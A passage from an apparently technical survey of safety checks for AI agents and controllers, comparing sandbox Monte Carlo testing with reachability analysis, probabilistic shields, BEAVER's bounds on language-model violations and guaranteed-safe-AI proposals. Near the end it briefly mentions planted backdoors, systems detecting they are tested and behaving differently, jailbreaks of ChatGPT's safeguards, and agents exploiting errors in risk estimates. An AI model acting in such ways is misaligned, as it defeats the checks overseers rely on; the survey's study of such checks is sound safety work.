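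Testing an action in a sandbox, a copy of the real system, works well when the action's effects stay inside the copy. The test can show that a command deletes the wrong folder, that an update breaks a program or that a changed permission exposes a file. The sandbox needs the same software versions, settings and data as the real system, because a missing dependency can hide the failure the check is meant to find.

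Effects outside the copy are harder to test. If a trial run sends a real email or charges a real card, the harm is already done, so the sandbox has to replace the mail server or bank with a stand-in. The stand-in is itself a model and can be wrong. It can record that the agent submitted a $40 payment, but it may not reproduce the bank's fraud checks or a second charge after a network fault. It also cannot show how the recipient of a message will respond. The survey treats human behaviour, including people's preferences, intentions and replies, as a separate modelling problem. Other users may also change a shared file between the test and the real action.

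Repeating a test adds nothing if the software always gives the same result. The useful randomness comes from the agent's later choices and the outside world, so a full Monte Carlo check would let the agent continue many times in the sandbox after the proposed action. This would address the short horizon of the sandbox in the November study, but it would use many tokens. An ordinary digital task in that study used about 135,000 tokens, so checking a single action with 59 complete continuations from the start of a task would use about 7.9 million.

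## How sampling compares with proof

A Monte Carlo check samples the futures its model allows. Other methods account for all of them, so they have no sampling error. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and exact probabilistic shields do this for robots and small planning problems, and the program BEAVER does it for short texts from language models. These methods need more detailed access to the model than sampling does, and often far more computation.

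### States from which failure is unavoidable

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so once it is 20 metres away it will crash whatever the driver does. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds every state from which the system can't avoid the forbidden region. Together with the forbidden region, these states form the *backward reachable tube*, which the system must stay out of.

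The calculation starts at the end of the horizon and works backwards. A margin ℓ(x) is positive in safe states and zero or negative in the forbidden region. At the last step, the value V of a state equals its margin. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the rule for each earlier step k:

V(x, k) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) }.

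Here u is the control input, d is the disturbance, and f gives the next state. The controller picks the best input, and d then takes its most harmful value. If V is zero or negative, the state is in the tube. A safety filter can let the main controller act if the worst possible next state is outside the tube, and otherwise apply the input that gives the highest V. ReGuard estimates a similar value for software agents.

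If the robot on the ledge can stand still, this filter stops it one cell from the drop, as model predictive shielding does, but without that method's tiny chance of missing the danger.

The two approaches differ more if the robot cannot stop and must walk for five steps. From five cells away, it falls only if it slips five times in a row, which has a probability of about one in 3,000. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability still puts this position in the tube because a fall is possible, however unlikely. This method's advantage is that engineers need to know only the largest possible disturbance, not how often each disturbance occurs.

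Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, say the method's strengths include handling bounded disturbances and general nonlinear motion. Its main weakness is that the computation needed to solve the equation on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, put the practical limit at about five variables. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) confirms that the grid still limits the classical method to small systems.

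### Neural networks in place of the grid

A neural network can learn an approximate value function without a grid. Feng and colleagues trained one for a system with 80 state variables, 79 of them controllable. The system splits into simpler parts, so they could compare the network with the exact solution. The task was to reach a target, and the network wrongly predicted success for about 2.1% of the states from which the system would fail.

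An error rate like this voids the original guarantee. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) says that using a network "improves the scalability but invalidates all safety guarantees". *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) says that approximation errors can put unsafe states in the learned safe set.

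One way to get a guarantee back is to sample. Lin and Bansal draw N random states from the learned safe set, simulate the learned controller from each one and count the failures, k. They then find a failure share ε for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, and β is the permitted chance of a wrong bound. This is the calculation behind the earlier table of runs and permitted violations, and with k = 0 it becomes the zero-failure rule. In a test with three cars and nine state variables, accepting a few failures lowered the assured safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%. In return, the certified safe volume grew from 0.56 to 0.81.

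Feng and colleagues use the same method, with a failure share of at most 1% and a β of one in ten billion, which requires 2,292 simulations if none fails. For a 13-variable drone flying through a gate, their network classed 3.73% of the state space as safe, and sampling certified 3.65%. Sampling certified no part of the safe sets learned by the two rival methods. The guarantee is statistical and applies to states drawn at random, so the unsafe share of up to 1% could still include states that the drone visits often.

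Formally verifying the network gives a stronger result than sampling. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network to mark out a safe region, then use an exact solver to prove that the region contains no forbidden state and that the backup controller always keeps the system inside it. During training, they search for states that violate either property and use them to correct the network. The proof can take a very long time because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly.

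Their filter prevented all violations in real races with a small car. However, their proof is about a second neural network that approximates the car's motion under the backup controller, so it guarantees the car's safety only if this approximation is exact throughout the safe region.

Learned filters are also fast once trained. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter for a racing car with eight state variables takes about 3 milliseconds per check. The 59-run shield for the cart-pole took 0.39 seconds, although the hardware and tasks were different.

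### Exact risks for each action

Exact probabilistic shields use probabilities, as the Monte Carlo check does, but calculate them without sampling. They need a finite model that lists the states, the actions, and the chance of each next state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a model checker to find the lowest violation probability that is still achievable after each action. The shield compares this figure with that of the safest available action. An action passes if

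δ × (its risk) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a 2% risk, the limit is 4%, and if every action is dangerous and the safest has a 30% risk, the limit is 60%. The system therefore always has at least one permitted action, but the shield does not enforce any fixed level of safety.

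These risks are calculated as if the system will act as safely as possible afterwards, so the shield can approve one risky action after another, a problem described in the first section. Assuming the worst later choices instead might leave the system with no permitted action.

They tested the shield on Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts. The full game has about 10⁵⁰ states. They reduced the number of states to about 10¹² by leaving out the dots that the player collects, which affect only the score. They then looked only ten steps ahead and calculated the danger from each ghost separately. The largest maze, with four ghosts, still took nearly 270,000 calculations and about six hours on one processor.

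In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, the player never won, with or without it, although the shield improved the average score. The shield calculated exact probabilities, but only ten steps ahead, which was not far enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

The probabilities were also exact only for a model that the researchers had estimated by observing the ghosts. They chose a short horizon partly because errors in this model accumulate over time.

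Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, describe a shield that calculates risks while the system is running, and only for states it could soon reach, instead of analysing the whole model in advance. A service robot travelling down a corridor, for example, does not have to choose a direction until it reaches the end, so the shield has time to analyse the options. They tested it on a two-player version of the game Snake.

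An exact calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many states, whereas sampling does when the permitted risk is small. On the ledge, adding up all 32 patterns of slips takes the same work whether the chance of a slip is 20% or one in a million, but ruling out a one-in-a-million risk by sampling takes about 3 million clean runs. The exact calculation can therefore take much less computation for a system with few states and very strict safety requirements.

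### A contest on language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives a probability for every possible next token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to bound the chance that a model's response breaks a rule. It treats the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that text.

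BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished text, using one run of the model (a forward pass) each time. A separate test checks whether each complete response breaks the rule. Suppose the responses that passed the test have a total probability of 60%, those that failed have 25%, and the remaining 15% is unexplored. The violation probability is then certainly between 25% and 40%. The user can stop at any time and still have a correct bound.

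Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search of this kind needs fewer forward passes to resolve every text above a chosen probability. The program drops unlikely tokens to save memory but counts their probability as unexplored, so the bounds stay correct.

They tested five open-weight models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- **Privacy:** the response must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus.
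- **Code:** a completed line of C or C++ must not match a list of insecure patterns.
- **Toxicity:** a classifier must not rate any opening part of the response as toxic.

Responses could be up to 16 tokens long for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with instructions designed to provoke violations. A prompt counted as risky if the violation probability was above 10%.

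On the code task, BEAVER certified 592 of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt as risky. The sampling verifier certified 485 and used 1.5 times as many forward passes. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many combinations as the sampling verifier did, and the sampling verifier used 4.4 times as many passes. On privacy, the two methods gave similar results, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks, and it left 40% to 54% of the code prompts undecided, depending on the model.

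The sampling verifier compared with BEAVER draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones it has seen, so its bounds, like BEAVER's, have no sampling error. It differs from the Monte Carlo check described in earlier sections because it doesn't use how often violations occur. The verifier works poorly when there are many possible responses and each one is improbable. For Llama-3.3-70B on toxicity, its lower and upper bounds on the violation probability averaged 3% and 99%, while BEAVER's averaged 76% and 98%. BEAVER also benefits from the toxicity rule, which counts every continuation of a toxic text as a violation, so BEAVER doesn't need to explore those continuations.

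A check that counts violations would do much better than the sampling verifier on such prompts. Suppose the true violation probability is 70%. Ten responses of up to 32 tokens take at most 320 forward passes, compared with BEAVER's average of 511 for this model. At least four of the ten will contain violations about 99% of the time. If the true probability were 10% or less, this would happen at most 1.3% of the time, so four violations are enough to call the prompt risky at 95% confidence. Counting can take less computation when the risk is far above the limit, provided the user accepts an occasional wrong verdict. The experiment shows that BEAVER is better for obtaining guaranteed bounds, but not that it is better than statistical sampling in general.

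Language models suit this approach because the list of possible tokens is finite and their probabilities are available exactly. BEAVER also examines the same system that will write the response, so there is no model error in the usual sense. Few other systems have these advantages. For example, the probabilities of a driver's next moves have to be estimated.

The main obstacle is length, because the number of plausible texts grows quickly with each token. The ordinary digital tasks in Zhao and colleagues' study of software agents used about 135,000 tokens, compared with 32 here. BEAVER could bound the chance that an agent proposes a particular short command, but it could not calculate what the command would do to a website or a bank account. BEAVER also needs access to the token probabilities and a fixed rule for judging responses. Its bounds do not cover other ways of choosing tokens, such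 as a lower temperature setting.

Wadhwa and colleagues combine BEAVER with sampling when there are too many cases to cover. They treat the 300 prompts as a random sample and put a Clopper–Pearson interval around the share that BEAVER certifies as risky. For privacy, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the possible prompts are risky for every model. For reasoning models, they sample the long chain of reasoning and use BEAVER only for the answer that follows. In the code task, when the draft in the reasoning passed the security test, the final answer was still certified risky 22% of the time with one model and 49% with the other.

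### How much assurance AI needs

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of highly capable or safety-critical AI should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach uses a world model that describes the effects of the AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the modelled effects against the specification. They rank verifiers on eleven levels.

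| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests that allows comparison between systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly varied details |
| 4 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
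| 7 | Level 6 combined with a search guided by internal states |
| 8 | Level 7 with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

In this ranking, strong guarantees require level 8, 9 or 10. The ranking doesn't place Monte Carlo checks, so their placement here is inferred from its definitions of the levels. A few simulations without an error bound resemble level 3. A check with a valid confidence interval comes closest to level 8, because it shows how large the risk could still be after a limited number of runs. The match is imperfect because level 8 includes a search guided by the system's internal states, and its formula measures how much of the state space the search has covered.

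The Monte Carlo check does not reach level 9, because a 95% bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time. Reducing that error rate to one in ten billion takes only about eight times as many clean runs, and the difference from level 9 then hardly matters in practice. Exact shields and BEAVER reach level 9 within their models.

World models have their own scale, from 0 to 5. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect, like those in the Atari experiments, is at level 1. Models proven to be consistent with the laws of physics are at level 4. A check could therefore combine a level 8 verifier with a level 1 world model, in which case improving the verifier would do little for safety.

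Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because a system can behave differently once it is in use. Somebody may have planted a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without the trigger, or the system may detect that it is being tested. They also note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had been evaluated for months. They admit that formal proofs currently take a lot of specialised work even for simple software, but they expect AI to automate much of it.

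In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), He, Fan and colleagues consider proof of complete safety unrealistic for robots and vehicles in open environments. Methods that cover every situation need too much computation there and must make very cautious assumptions. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody has shown that a self-driving car will never crash. Ordinary simulation is feasible but can underestimate the danger. The researchers instead propose proving that the remaining risk is below a limit and then lowering the limit over time, which they call "provable probabilistic safety".

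The cited limits are one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft, one in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects, and five in ten million per head of population for self-driving cars, a level that half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. Plain sampling would need 30,000 clean trials for the robot and 3 billion clean flight hours for the aircraft.

To reduce this work, He and colleagues would first use formal methods to prove that as many situations as possible are safe. They would then simulate the rest and require that

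observed failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < limit.

System error comes from differences between the simulated robot and the real one, and environment error comes from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. If the best available limit on the environment error is one in 1,000, no number of runs can show that the risk is below one in 10,000. He and colleagues suggest ways to estimate the system and environment errors but say that both are difficult to estimate, so this part of the proof is still missing for complex systems.

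Like He and colleagues, Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounds on the probability of harm, and their definition of guaranteed safe AI allows for several kinds of probabilistic assurance. The two groups disagree more deeply about how to represent unknowns, such as how a person will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours and verifying safety for every one of them, while He and colleagues prefer a probability distribution learned from data.

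In tests of the driving monitor FORCE-OPT, the worst-case calculation missed no collisions, but it would make a car brake in almost half of all harmless situations, making it hardly usable. The calibrated predictor raised far fewer false alarms, but its 3% miss rate in Singapore is far above the limits that He and colleagues cite.

### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where several models, or theories, fit the data and it is unknown which one is right. Averaging their predictions can hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts. Using the highest risk that any theory predicts cannot underestimate the true risk, but a single implausible theory could then block every action. The paper's solution is to consider only theories that are still plausible given the data.

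Suppose that after some observations, three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the risk of an action under each theory is 1%, 4% and 60%, respectively. The weighted average risk is 4.7%, so the action would pass a 5% limit. The cautious method lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories above it. It then uses the highest risk among the theories it keeps. With α = 0.1, it drops the last theory, because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%. The highest remaining risk is 4%, so the action passes. With α = 0.03, it keeps all three theories, and the action fails with a risk of 60%.

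If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk among the remaining theories is at least the true risk at every step. In the example, each theory started with probability one third, so 90% confidence requires α below 0.033, which rules out the more permissive setting of 0.1. This guarantee does not require independent observations. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler rule for independent data, but it holds only after enough observations, and the theorem does not give the number.

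The method resembles the robust shield for games, which plans against the worst model within its confidence intervals. It could also work with sampling. The checker would simulate the action under each plausible theory and block it if any estimated risk was too high.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 possible settings for the rewards, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee required an α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the method rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With moderate values of α, the method performed much like the weighted average, but those values are too large for the guarantee.

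All this assumes that the true theory is on the list. If every theory omits the same danger, choosing the most cautious one won't reveal it. Bengio and colleagues list other open problems, including excessive caution, the computation needed to find the plausible theories, and the possibility that an agent may learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

### Proofs also depend on a model

A proof that an action is safe is no better than the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues defend proof on the grounds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. But such a system may need an accurate model only of the situations its plan involves, and people may be unable to extract or understand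 that model.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proven safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is 90.5%, so the proof leaves a risk of up to 9.5%. If 299 runs sampled from the same model all finished without a failure, they would show at 95% confidence that the modelled risk is below 1%, making the total risk at most 10.5%. In this example, replacing sampling with a proof lowers the bound on risk by one percentage point, while halving the model error would lower it by nearly five.

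Proof is more useful when the model is accurate and the permitted risk is very small, because sampling needs an enormous number of runs to check for such a small risk. Proof also prevents an unsafe action from passing by chance after repeated attempts, because an exact calculation rejects it every time.

A proof also depends on a model, but it can rely on weaker assumptions than a Monte Carlo check. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability covers every gust up to a certain strength, however often each one occurs, and a verifier can cover every behaviour on a list, however likely each one is. A Monte Carlo check needs probabilities for the gusts and behaviours before it can draw samples, and its result is wrong if those probabilities are wrong.

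Neither method protects against anything outside the model. The proof for the mountain-car controller was correct, but it did not cover the tiny starting speed that sometimes made the controller fail. Sampling found the failures only because Sinha and colleagues had thought to add that speed to their simulation.
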